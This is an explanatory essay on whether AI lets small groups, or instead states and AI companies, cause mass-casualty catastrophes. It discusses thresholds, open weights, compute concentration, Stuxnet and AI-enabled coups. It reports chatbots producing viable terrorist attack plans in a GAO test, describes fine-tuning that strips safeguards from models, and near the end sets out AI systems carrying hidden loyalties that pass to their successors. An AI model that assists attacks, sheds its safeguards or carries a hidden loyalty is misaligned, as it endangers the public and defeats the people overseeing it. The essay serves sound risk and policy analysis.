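# Does AI put mass destruction within reach of small groups, or return it to states? Computing power, open weights and the smallest capable actor

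## What determines how small a catastrophe-capable actor can be

The smallest capable actor is the one with the fewest people, the least money and the least skill that could still cause a catastrophe of a stated size. For nuclear weapons, that actor is a state. In 2019, nine states had such weapons and no group outside government was thought ever to have had one, according to Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. For biological and chemical weapons, and for attacks on computer networks, the minimum is harder to determine. Artificial intelligence (AI) may change it, because AI systems now answer scientific questions, write software and carry out long tasks, work for which an attacker would once have needed specialists.

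Only a few organisations own enough computing power, or "compute", to build a leading AI system, which favours the rich and powerful. But running a finished system is cheap, and some developers publish theirs for anyone to download, which helps everyone else, including people who mean harm. People disagree about what this combination means for how small an actor could cause a catastrophe, partly because they have catastrophes of very different sizes in mind.

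### The catastrophe threshold

The catastrophe threshold is the level of deaths or damage above which an event counts as a catastrophe. One of the lowest in law comes from California's SB 53, a 2025 act on the developers of the largest AI models. The text in AGORA (2025), an archive of AI legislation, defines "catastrophic risk" as a risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Legislators could easily have picked another number, since an earlier version of the bill had "more than 100 people", according to a committee analysis for the California Assembly. New York's RAISE Act uses 50 or more, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*.

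Developers and researchers use other figures. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, considered only attack scenarios with at least 100 casualties. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Bostrom's threshold for "civilizational devastation" is far higher. It requires the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's population of about eight billion is 1.2 billion people, about 24 million times the Californian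 figure.

One person can already kill enough people to meet the threshold in California's SB 53. In July 2011 Anders Behring Breivik, acting alone, shot dead 69 people on the Norwegian island of Utøya, hours after his bomb had killed eight in Oslo. SB 53 would not have applied, because AI played no part. The act covers only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. It also excludes harm from information a model provides if that information is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. Judged by death toll alone, the smallest capable actor is already one person, so AI cannot lower the minimum, but it could still change how many such people try and how many succeed.

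Only the superpowers are known to have had the capability to cause destruction at Bostrom's threshold. He puts their combined arsenals at a peak of 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986, more than enough to devastate civilisation. Most of the argument about AI concerns the enormous range of destruction between the Utøya attack and what that arsenal could cause.

Bostrom also imagines five semi-skilled people working for a year to make one of two weapons. If they make one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, he expects the great majority of cities to escape, and he doubts that civilisation as a whole is at stake. If they make a biological agent that kills billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years, since one willing team would be enough. We therefore can't judge much from a team's size and skills without knowing what its weapon does.

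Thresholds also differ in whether they add incidents together. SB 53 counts each incident by itself. Bostrom allows for hundreds of unconnected people who each destroy one city and between them devastate civilisation, although none of them could do it alone. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, offer a simple way to keep the parts separate, a standard formula from risk assessment:

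expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

If less skilled or poorer people become capable of an attack, attempts may become more frequent, because there are vastly more individuals than states. If attempts were ten times as frequent but a tenth as severe, expected harm would stay the same, but the worst single event could fall below a threshold it would otherwise have exceeded.

### What an attacker needs

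Whatever the threshold, an attacker needs seven things: intent, knowledge, practical skill, materials, organisation, secrecy and delivery. Gupta and colleagues divide an attack similarly, under headings such as resource acquisition, production, delivery and operational security. (Their volunteers had no intent to attack, so the researchers gave each one an invented attacker's life history and motives.) Strength in one requirement mostly does not make up for the lack of another. For example, a group with excellent knowledge but no materials has no weapon. Help with one requirement therefore changes the outcome only where that requirement was the obstacle.

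Software supplies knowledge more readily than anything else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed review of the science, notes that much of the relevant information was already on the internet, but finds that AI systems let a novice find it faster and get it explained for the case at hand.

Practical skill is harder to judge. Much of it is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and written instructions do not convey. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites an estimate that in 2022 about 30,000 people worldwide had the skills to follow even basic protocols for assembling a virus. If AI could pass on those skills, the number would grow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that AI systems can provide some kinds of tacit knowledge, for instance by helping to troubleshoot laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes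 limited tacit knowledge as a significant barrier for non-experts, but also reports a later analysis arguing that specialists have overstated that barrier. On the military side, Kempkey and colleagues argue that fighters in conflict zones learn how to use a technology under real conditions, and that openly available AI does not teach this.

Software cannot supply materials or equipment. A program can advise a buyer, but the buyer still needs a seller, a licence and a delivery. *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out a partial exception in automated "cloud laboratories", which carry out experiments on instructions that customers send over the internet. Even there, a company runs the machines and can refuse an order.

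AI agents could reduce a group's need for organisation by taking over planning, programming and paperwork that would otherwise require more members. An agent is a model connected to tools such as a web browser or a code editor so that it can plan and carry out a task in many steps. Agents cannot do manual work themselves, which limits how far they could replace people in a workshop or a laboratory.

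Fewer members would also help with secrecy, since any accomplice might talk. Kempkey and colleagues see this as a main attraction of AI for a plotter, who gets something like the guidance of other people while keeping the security of working alone. But the effect on secrecy depends on which AI the plotter uses. A company that runs a model as a service can watch for suspicious requests and close accounts, but nobody can do this if the model runs on the plotter's own computer.

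AI can influence intent as well as capability. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, expects propaganda and recruitment to be among the most important terrorist uses of AI, and both are ways of creating intent in other people. Bostrom assumes that a few people in any large population would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. In his view, the danger depends on how many of those people also have the means.

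Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons have to reach their victims physically, while a cyberattack is software sent over a network. Materials and delivery are therefore hardly obstacles to a cyberattack, and AI could in principle supply most of what an attacker needs. So the smallest capable actor may differ for each kind of harm, even at the same threshold.

### How developers make a model and who can run it

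An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has them can run the model and change it. The developer finds the weights through training, in which computers feed the model huge quantities of text, images or other data and adjust the weights slightly after each mistake. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first stage of training, which uses the most computing power, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading model from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

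Inference, which means running the finished model to get answers or actions from it, costs far less than training. Its cost matters more than it did a few years ago, though, because many recent models work through a problem in written steps before they answer. They do better with more compute for those steps, so two people with the same weights and different budgets may get different results.

Developers choose how much access to give. With a closed model, outsiders send requests to the developer's service and never see the weights. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them on their own or rented machines. Open release lets researchers inspect a model and lets poorer users build on work they could never have paid for. It is also irreversible, because the developer cannot recall the copies. Open-weight models lag behind the frontier, meaning the most capable models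 at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, put the lag at less than a year. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August, puts it at only several months.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further to change what it does, at a small fraction of the original cost. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on X-ray images to make it better at reading them.

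Safeguards are measures that keep a model from helping with harm. Developers train some of them into the weights, so that the model refuses certain requests. The service around the model adds filters on inputs and outputs, and staff or software that look for misuse. These do not come with downloaded weights, and if a developer does supply a filter, the user can leave it off. Trained refusals do come with the weights, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that malicious users can undo them by fine-tuning. The open-weight models that small actors can get thus lag behind the frontier and have weaker protection against misuse.

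### A ladder of actors

There are many kinds of actor between one person and a superpower, and the term "non-state actor" covers too many of them to be very useful. The scale below has seven levels.

| Actor | What it has | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | One person's time, savings and skills | Nobody to share the physical work with |
| Small cell | A few people who trust each other, modest funds | Few specialists, and every member could give the plan away |
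| Well-funded group | Many members, premises, large sums of money | Police attention and no legal cover |
| State-backed militia | Fighters, with arms, money and training from a government | The patron's consent |
| Small state | Laboratories, a budget, legal authority on its own territory | Fear of retaliation, and little compute |
| Major power | Large armed forces, intelligence services, influence over AI companies | Rivals of similar strength |
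| Leading AI company | Frontier models before anyone else has them, and the compute to run many copies | The law of the country it works in, and no armed force |

The first three rungs are for small actors, who don't have a state's money, laboratories or legal protection. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, belongs on the third. A militia is a borderline case because it has some of what a state can provide but may lose it at short notice. The company ranks at the top because of its models and compute, though even the smallest state would be stronger militarily.

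What an actor can do depends on both size and skill. A trained virologist working alone could do far more with a laboratory than a school-leaver could. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) therefore sorts biological threats by expertise and facilities as well as by numbers. Its novices know less biology than an undergraduate and have only basic equipment at home. Its "highly skilled individuals" work alone with postdoctoral expertise and limited access to facilities, and its "moderately capable groups" have hundreds of researchers and the sort of laboratory found in a biotech company. Skill also matters when interpreting experiments. For their biological scenarios, Gupta and colleagues recruited people who had passed at least one college-level life sciences course but had not finished a degree in the field, so their results provide little evidence about complete beginners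 or trained virologists.

There are three competing views of what AI does to this ladder. The first is that AI gives small groups the means of mass destruction, because downloadable models put expert help within reach of cells and individuals. This concern is behind both the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* and Lopez Conte's *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (2026). The second is that AI returns the advantage to states and large companies, because the owners of the most compute get the strongest models first and can run them on the largest scale, for defence as well as attack. The third is that skill, materials and organisation still set the limit, and that terrorists will go on preferring tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), West Point's counterterrorism journal, says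 they have always preferred such tools.

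## The view that AI gives small groups the means of mass destruction

In 2000, long before anyone could download an AI model, Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, argued that knowledge alone might one day be enough for mass destruction. In "Why the future doesn't need us", an essay for the magazine *Wired*, he expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to produce things that could copy themselves, and according to The Register (2000) he thought this more dangerous than the weapons of the twentieth century. A nuclear programme needs rare materials and large plants, which inspectors can look for, but Joy's new technologies would need neither. In a passage that appears in *Manifest Technology*, a preview of one of his public lectures, he wrote of "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and complained that the Pugwash conferences, where scientists have discussed arms control since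 1957, had begun about 15 years too late.

Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, had similar fears. In *Our Final Century* (2003) he bet $1,000 that bioterror or a biological accident would kill a million people by 2020. No terrorist attack came close to that toll. Scientists have not settled where the virus behind Covid-19 came from, so it is unclear whether an accident reached it.

### Easy nukes

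Bostrom gave the worry its most careful form in 2019, starting with the physicist Leo Szilard. On 12 September 1933 Szilard read in his newspaper that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy out of atoms as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later found that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to make one.

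"We were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard," Bostrom writes. Had it been easy, Szilard could not have kept the method secret for long. If he had refused to explain himself, other physicists would have gone on publishing, and if he had explained, he would have spread the secret. If a government had closed its physics departments, the expelled students would have tried to guess why, and scientists abroad would have found the method anyway. No one could have collected all the glass and batteries. In the ending Bostrom calls optimistic, nihilists, extortionists and the merely curious destroy many cities, and governments then keep order through informers, police raids and constant digital monitoring. In the other, law and order collapse and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

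Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. If technology keeps developing, he argues, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone abhors, and governments cannot reliably solve problems that need all of them to cooperate. A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", also want mass destruction even if they would suffer for it themselves.

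Bostrom can call the world vulnerable even if a weapon is harder to make than one built from glass and batteries. The more a single incident would destroy, the more difficult he allows it to be to cause. He also allows that a period of vulnerability can end if somebody develops an affordable defence.

Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. His thought experiment is a good argument that secrecy and bans would fail against a weapon that easy to make, but it is not evidence that such a weapon exists. The economist Robin Hanson pressed this point in a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He wrote that many people in the technology world say guns, bombs, germs, hacking and the rest are letting ever smaller groups do ever more damage, but that he had not seen a data series showing such a trend for any of them.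 Hanson's complaint counts more against Joy and Rees than against Bostrom, because a black ball would not show up in a trend until somebody had discovered it.

As a partial remedy, Bostrom suggests that governments could let a few closely monitored companies sell made-to-order DNA as a service, instead of letting anybody buy a machine that makes it. Closed AI models work in much the same way, with companies selling access to models they run themselves, while open weights let every user run their own copy.

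### The Belfer Center's predictions

On 15 October 2026, the computer scientist Stephen Casper and his co-authors at Harvard's Belfer Center published the fullest recent statement of the view, a "pre-mortem" on the first major terrorist attack that AI makes possible. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out how it happened. The paper has two invented scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack may occur. In Pazzanese's interview *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Casper defined a major event using the same low thresholds for casualties and damage as California's SB 53.

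Casper expects the harm to come through biology, chemistry or a cyberattack, the fields that AI companies and government institutes already worry about most. He also predicts that the attackers will probably have used either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards. This second prediction would be hard to disprove. An attack with a well-guarded closed model would count against it, but many people would then conclude that the safeguards must have been poor. Casper's threshold is also so low that an attack that killed 60 people could match everything he predicts and still be far too small to support Bostrom's hypothesis.

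According to the Belfer Center's *Technical AI Governance Research* page, the predictions draw on safety science and on three years of cases in which criminals misused frontier AI. Those cases are good evidence about how people get round safeguards but weaker evidence about mass killing, since most criminals want money.

For *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, one of the co-authors, Juelich (2026), interviewed former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, in summer 2025 and early 2026. They told her that the group had begun using AI years before, and she found that it now used AI in combat as well as in daily business. She also cites a test by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's audit agency, which reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked.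 The plans included mass-casualty bombings in American cities and strikes on the electrical grid.

Boko Haram was one of the world's deadliest groups before it had any AI, so Juelich's interviews are stronger evidence of willingness than of a new scale of killing. The auditors' test concerns planning, which is only part of what an attack needs, but it does weaken the idea that closed models, unlike open ones, are safe.

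The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) treats the spread of AI to malicious actors as an arms control problem. *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025) announced a project to map how such actors could get AI capabilities, and then to judge whether existing non-proliferation and arms control agreements could help. Lopez Conte, writing for the institute in November 2026, sees growing risks in the spread of open-source AI among malicious non-state actors and says policy has not kept pace with the technology.

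Calling the spread of AI models "proliferation" invites a comparison with nuclear weapons that can mislead. Nuclear inspectors can account for uranium and visit known sites, but nobody can count the copies of a file on private computers. However, a downloaded model is a general-purpose tool that may or may not help someone build a weapon, whereas a warhead already is one.

### The argument in steps

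Put together, the case runs roughly as follows.

1. Much dangerous information is already public. Attackers have mostly lacked the skill to use it.
2. AI models supply that skill, and each generation supplies more of it.
3. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them.
4. A small number of people want to kill on a very large scale.
5. Sooner or later, therefore, some of those people will have a model that is good enough.

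The claim about skill is plainly wrong for nuclear weapons, where the obstacle is obtaining the material. For biological weapons it is plausible but disputed. Researchers at RAND argue that specialists exaggerate how hard the practical skill is to acquire. The claim probably fits cyberattacks best.

Trials in biology have begun to measure whether models pass on skill, but the argument's supporters mostly reason from programming. Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, observes that AI has turned mediocre engineers into good ones and people who were not engineers into builders. "Raising the capability floor is as revolutionary as blowing away the ..." he writes. Fishman used to direct research at West Point's Combating Terrorism Center and now helps run Cinder, a company that sells safety services to AI developers, a commercial interest that he declares. The comparison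 with programming may make the argument look stronger than it is, because a programmer can test code in seconds and try again for free, which is rarely possible in laboratory work.

Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that publication is final. This matters because attackers need only one release. If nine developers hold back a dangerous model and a tenth publishes its equivalent, attackers are as well off as if all ten had published. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight policy, therefore recommends that developers release a model only when credible evidence shows they can effectively mitigate its risks. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models: Wonderful, Terrible & Inevitable*, Casper said that making these models safer was probably the most important use for research on safeguards. He warned that 2026 would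 be a very big year for the models and their risks.

Fishman agrees that open models, which are free and run on fairly simple devices, will give terrorists "tremendous opportunities". But he expects small groups to use them mainly for targeted attacks, probably with drones and probably within a few years. He thinks catastrophic scale is irrelevant to many of these groups, because terrorists want a political result and often calibrate their violence carefully to get it. He also notes that somebody has to make, store and distribute a biological weapon. He therefore holds the small-group view with some conviction at the Californian threshold, but at much higher thresholds he treats it only as a possibility worth preparing for.

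### Why the number of actors matters

Suppose that N actors could attempt a catastrophe. Each has a chance q of trying in a given year, and each attempt has a chance s of succeeding. The chance that one particular actor causes a catastrophe that year is then qs, and the chance that he does not is 1 − qs. If the actors are independent of one another, the chance that none of them does is (1 − qs) multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one catastrophe is what remains:

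yearly risk = 1 − (1 − qs)^N

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of ten states has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and each of 100,000 individuals has a 1 in a million chance.

| | 10 states | 100,000 individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per actor per year (qs) | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| Risk in one year | about 0.1% | about 9.5% |
| Risk over ten years | about 1% | about 63% |

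Each individual is a hundredth as dangerous as each state, but there are 10,000 times as many individuals, so the yearly risk from individuals is nearly a hundred times as high. This arithmetic underlies the fear of small actors. A government can watch ten states closely and threaten each with retaliation, but it cannot do that with 100,000 people, almost all of whom will never do anything wrong.

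John Sotos, a physician, published a model of the same kind in 2017, in *Biotechnology and the Lifetime of Technical Civilizations*. He suggested that astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations because biotechnology may destroy them. His model has two parameters, one for how deadly a civilisation's biotechnology is and one for the psychology of its members. He showed that a civilisation's expected lifetime is less than 1 divided by their product. Sotos estimated the biological parameter from PubMed, an index of medical research, and got a median survival time for our own civilisation of decades to centuries, even with optimistic assumptions about psychology. The estimate treats people who can publish in biology as able to end civilisation, which is a big assumption. If the true number of capable people is a thousand times smaller, the lifetime is a thousand times longer.

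### Independence, intent and success

The formula assumes that each actor's chance of causing a catastrophe is independent of the others', but real attackers would have a lot in common. Many would use the same few models and face the same vaccines and police. Suppose, to change the invented example, that there is a 1 in 10 chance that the open models of the day are good enough for an attack. If they are, each individual's yearly chance is 1 in 100,000, and if they are not, it is zero. The average chance per person is still 1 in a million, but the risk in the first year falls from 9.5 per cent to 6.3 per cent. Over ten years, if the models stay the same, it falls from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent. The formula therefore overstates the long-run risk when this uncertainty is shared. But the bad case is also worse, because if the models do work, the expected number of catastrophes is about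 one a year.

Actors also respond to one another. A successful attack might inspire imitators, which would raise q, or frighten governments into imposing controls that would lower s. Casper told Pazzanese that if his paper failed to prevent a first attack, he hoped it would at least help people prevent a second or third.

Intent is the hardest number to estimate. A chance of 1 in a million could mean that 1 person in 10,000 tries each year and 1 attempt in 100 succeeds. The 100,000 people would then make about ten attempts a year, nearly all of them failures, and the police would probably notice some. It could also mean that 1 person in a million tries each year and always succeeds, so that an attempt comes about once a decade, with no earlier failures as a warning. The absence of known attempts is therefore good evidence that frequent, clumsy attempts aren't happening, but it does little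 to rule out rare, competent ones.

The value of q also varies between people. People who train for years in a laboratory have colleagues who might notice something wrong, and a career to lose. If AI lets someone skip those years, the newly capable may include a higher share of dangerous people than the old experts did, so a formula with one q for everyone could understate the risk. Fishman's point about calibrated violence suggests the formula could instead overstate it, increasingly so as the threshold rises, because far fewer people want a billion deaths than want fifty.

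The formula also helps to explain why Bostrom asks for so much policing. When the risk is low, halving the number of willing people roughly halves the chance of a catastrophe in a given year. But if the weapon became so easy that the 100,000 would cause five catastrophes in an average year, the chance of at least one would be 99.3 per cent, and halving the number of willing people would only lower it to 91.8 per cent.

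Most of the disagreement about AI is over s, the chance per actor. The result in the first example was alarming only because the number of actors rose 10,000-fold while the chance per actor fell 100-fold. If that chance had also fallen 10,000-fold, to 1 in 100 million, the yearly risk would have stayed at 0.1 per cent. Kempkey and colleagues, who studied how conflicts that do not involve great powers could spread AI capabilities, think AI is pushing success rates up. They judge it "likely or probable" that more such conflict would raise the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, particularly biological terrorism. They base this mainly on the transfer of AI capabilities to new groups and on AI's help with planning. They are less confident that AI will help attackers coordinate, or that the number of attempts or the severity of attacks will rise. They acknowledge that a 2024 study by Mouton,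 Lucas and Guest found no significant improvement in the planning of biological attacks, though it used different methods and measures.

A higher s for one kind of attack is little evidence of a higher s for another. An individual's chance of building a nuclear bomb is close to zero with or without AI, so 100,000 individuals add almost nothing to the risk. Working alone may be much less of a disadvantage in a cyberattack if the attacker has a good enough model, so the number of possible attackers could add a lot to the risk.

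## The view that AI returns the advantage to states and large companies

An attacker's chance of success depends partly on the defender, and defenders have AI too. A group with a downloaded model might find a weakness in a bank's software, but the bank and its government can search the same software with many more copies of a better, perhaps unreleased, model. If the richest actors improve fastest, a small group could become far more capable and still fall further behind the people trying to stop it.

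The gap could widen even if nobody held the others back. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on what might follow if AI greatly speeds up research, describes a group that is ahead of everyone else on the same path of economic growth. At a steady growth rate, the group would stay the same multiple ahead, but if growth accelerates, it reaches the faster growth first and the multiple rises. In a made-up example, output takes eight years to double, then four, then two, then one. A group four years ahead starts with 1.4 times as much output as its rival, and has twice as much after eight years and almost five times as much after eleven. Nobody knows whether AI will make whole economies grow like this, but the arithmetic explains why some people expect a modest early lead to become decisive.

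### Who owns the compute, and who uses it

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. To add up different chips, Epoch converts each into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, based on the maximum number of simple operations it can perform per second. The conversion is rough because a chip's usefulness depends on the task.

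Epoch AI bases its figures on company disclosures and analysts' estimates, and it revises them. An earlier version put the five companies' share at the start of 2024 at about 60 per cent, three points lower than the current version does. The eight-point rise since the start of 2024 is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain. Epoch AI also says that its estimates for China leave out smuggled chips and that a significant minority of the world's compute falls under "Other". We therefore can't use the data to work out how much compute a particular government has, let alone a particular group.

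Companies often use AI chips that other companies own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies, while Google and Meta use much of theirs for tasks such as choosing which advertisements to show. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) gives the newest figures on use, covering five leading developers.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
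|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The ranges overlap so much that Google DeepMind may well have had more than OpenAI. The order may also have changed during 2026, since SpaceX now rents out some of its capacity, including to Anthropic and Google.

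The five central estimates add up to about 6.1 million. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026), a researcher put the world's working total at the end of 2025 at roughly 16 million, or 12 million if new chips take six months to install instead of three. The five developers would have about 38 per cent of the larger total or 51 per cent of the smaller. He tentatively concluded that they probably used less than half. The rest went to uses such as recommendation systems, scientific models, weaker language models and, probably, open-weight models.

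So the use of computing power is less concentrated than its ownership, but that may change. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in two years. If two companies that now use 20 per cent of the world's compute quadrupled theirs every year while the world total tripled, they would use 40 per cent in two and a half years and about 80 per cent in five. Epoch AI offers this only as a naive illustration. It also notes that spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year and is not guaranteed to keep growing so fast.

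All of these are companies, and a state benefits from their compute only if it can buy, regulate or commandeer it. Unlike most other states, the United States can do all three. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a 2026 forum post, predicts that governments will increasingly see access to frontier models as a matter of sovereignty, because a state that needs an American company's permission to defend its own networks is not fully sovereign over them. On compute alone, AI may return the advantage to one or two major powers and a few companies, while leaving a small state in a position closer to that of a well-funded group.

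### Money and organisation

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that who adopts a new way of fighting depends on how much money it takes and how much an organisation has to change to use it. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. States that cannot afford an innovation look for an alternative, such as an alliance with someone who can. Fewer states adopt an innovation if they would also have to rebuild their recruitment, training and doctrine. Innovations that require both a lot of money and a lot of organisational change therefore favour rich, adaptable powers. Horowitz's cases include aircraft carriers, battlefleets and nuclear weapons.

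Horowitz also applies his theory to suicide terrorism, which almost any group could afford, so the theory has to use rigidity to explain why some groups adopted it and others didn't. He measured rigidity by a group's age. Critics writing in H-Diplo/ISSF, a scholarly forum on international security, replied that size would be a better measure. A group that is both young and small presumably has little to reorganise on either measure.

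Adoption-capacity theory gives good reason to expect concentration among developers of leading AI models, but much weaker reason to expect it among users. Training a leading model takes a lot of money and a large, specialised organisation, so Horowitz's reasoning implies that few developers will succeed, and few have. Someone who downloads finished weights needs neither. An army that wants to use them must rewrite procedures, retrain officers and decide who answers for a machine's mistakes, while a cell of four people can start using them the same day.

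Horowitz's argument becomes harder to apply if AI does the organising. Planning, dividing up tasks and checking results are much of what he means by organisational capacity, and a small group could get some of that from software. But large organisations would gain too. A guest interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez said that armies have squads, platoons and battalions mainly because of the limits of human cognition. One commander cannot give separate orders to 10,000 soldiers, but an AI system might be able to, and it could react faster than a chain of officers.

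Whether better coordination favours states or small groups probably depends on what they are coordinating. A four-person cell with perfect planning still has only four people, whereas an army has 10,000 soldiers, plus vehicles and aircraft. In physical conflict, better coordination should therefore favour the side that already has more people and equipment. In a cyberattack, copies of a model do the work, and the attacker can use as many as he can pay to run. Computing power then matters a great deal if an attack takes thousands of copies, but hardly at all if it takes ten.

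### What Stuxnet cost

Cyberattack is a hard case for the view that states will keep their advantage, because software is free to copy and needs no factory. By about 2010, many officials and scholars believed that the internet gave weak actors an advantage over strong ones, that attack was becoming easier and defence harder, and that anonymous attackers had no reason to fear retaliation. Jon Lindsay's *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) tested these beliefs on Stuxnet, the best example then available. Stuxnet was a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer. It disrupted Iran's uranium enrichment in 2010 and was the first network attack known to have caused physical damage across a border.

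Lindsay reached the opposite conclusion on all three points. He found that cyber weapons slightly increased the power of the strong over the weak. Stuxnet's complexity suggested that attack was harder, and defence more feasible, than most people assumed. He also found that cyber options are most attractive when deterrence works, presumably because a state that fears open war has a reason to choose something less overt.

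Lindsay gave more detail a year later in *A Cyber Disagreement* (2014), an exchange of letters with Lucas Kello, an Oxford scholar who thought that cyber weapons did call for new theories of conflict. Lindsay notes that the Bush administration reportedly authorised $300 million for joint covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme. That sum left out the staff, equipment and experience that the American and Israeli intelligence agencies already had. The attack followed years of planning and reconnaissance, and even then it only made enrichment less efficient. Lindsay thinks the planners held back because they were afraid of being caught.

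The $300 million covered several projects, so Stuxnet alone may have cost less. Stuxnet is also a single case, and a slightly awkward one for Lindsay. Iran had kept default passwords and had not fixed publicly known flaws. He fairly concludes that better defence would have been cheap, but these lapses also mean that one of the country's most important sites was poorly defended.

A bigger problem is that Lindsay's argument concerns attackers with political aims. He argues that most cyber weapons are useless as threats, because a victim who knows about the weakness can fix it, and that people seldom cause harm that doesn't benefit them. This is a good reason to expect restraint from governments, but not from Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", who want the destruction itself and have no need to limit an attack or hide it afterwards.

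AI also changes the cost of such an operation. Much of the cost Lindsay describes was the working time of experts, who had to study the target, write the code and plan the operation, and a capable agent can take over some of that work. In 2026 Anthropic considered its model Claude Mythos too dangerous for public release. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* reports that testers at Britain's AI Security Institute found the model could carry out multi-stage attacks, and could find and exploit software weaknesses by itself. The price of expertise in 2010 is therefore a poor guide to its price now. But the operation involved more than software. Lindsay cites press reports that Israel tested the worm before using it, and a small group that wanted to rehearse an attack on industrial machinery would need access to similar machines.

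### When a few people command the strongest AI

Concentration can also make the smallest capable actor smaller, but only in number of people. We have been counting people, money and skill together because small groups usually lack all three. The heads of leading AI companies and major states have enormous resources, but today they also need thousands of people to do what they ask. If AI did those people's work, the smallest capable actor could be one person running one of the richest organisations in the world.

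In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could help a small group seize control of a country. They consider systems that surpass the best human experts at skills such as developing weapons, planning strategy and attacking computer networks.

- Leaders could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that are loyal to them alone. Even dictators have always depended on staff who might refuse.
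- Someone could build a hidden loyalty into AI systems that appear to obey the law. If those systems then helped to design their successors, the loyalty could pass from one generation to the next until it reached the army.
- A few executives or officials could keep the most capable AI for themselves, and use it to plan, persuade and design weapons while their opponents had nothing comparable.

Davidson said on episode 46 of the AXRP podcast (2025) that after a military coup in Ghana, so many parts of society were dissatisfied that the officers ended up handing back power, because the country could not function without everyone else. American soldiers are strongly loyal to the constitution and expect the same of one another, so a president would find it very hard to get their help with a coup. Robots would have whatever loyalties their makers gave them, and Davidson thinks it might be legal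 under current law to program military robots simply to follow the head of state. There is also pressure to build them. In Defense Priorities' *Rise of the AI Soldiers* (2026), Jennifer Kavanagh, the think tank's director of military analysis, says that the appeal of automating things and taking humans out of the loop is "extremely high".

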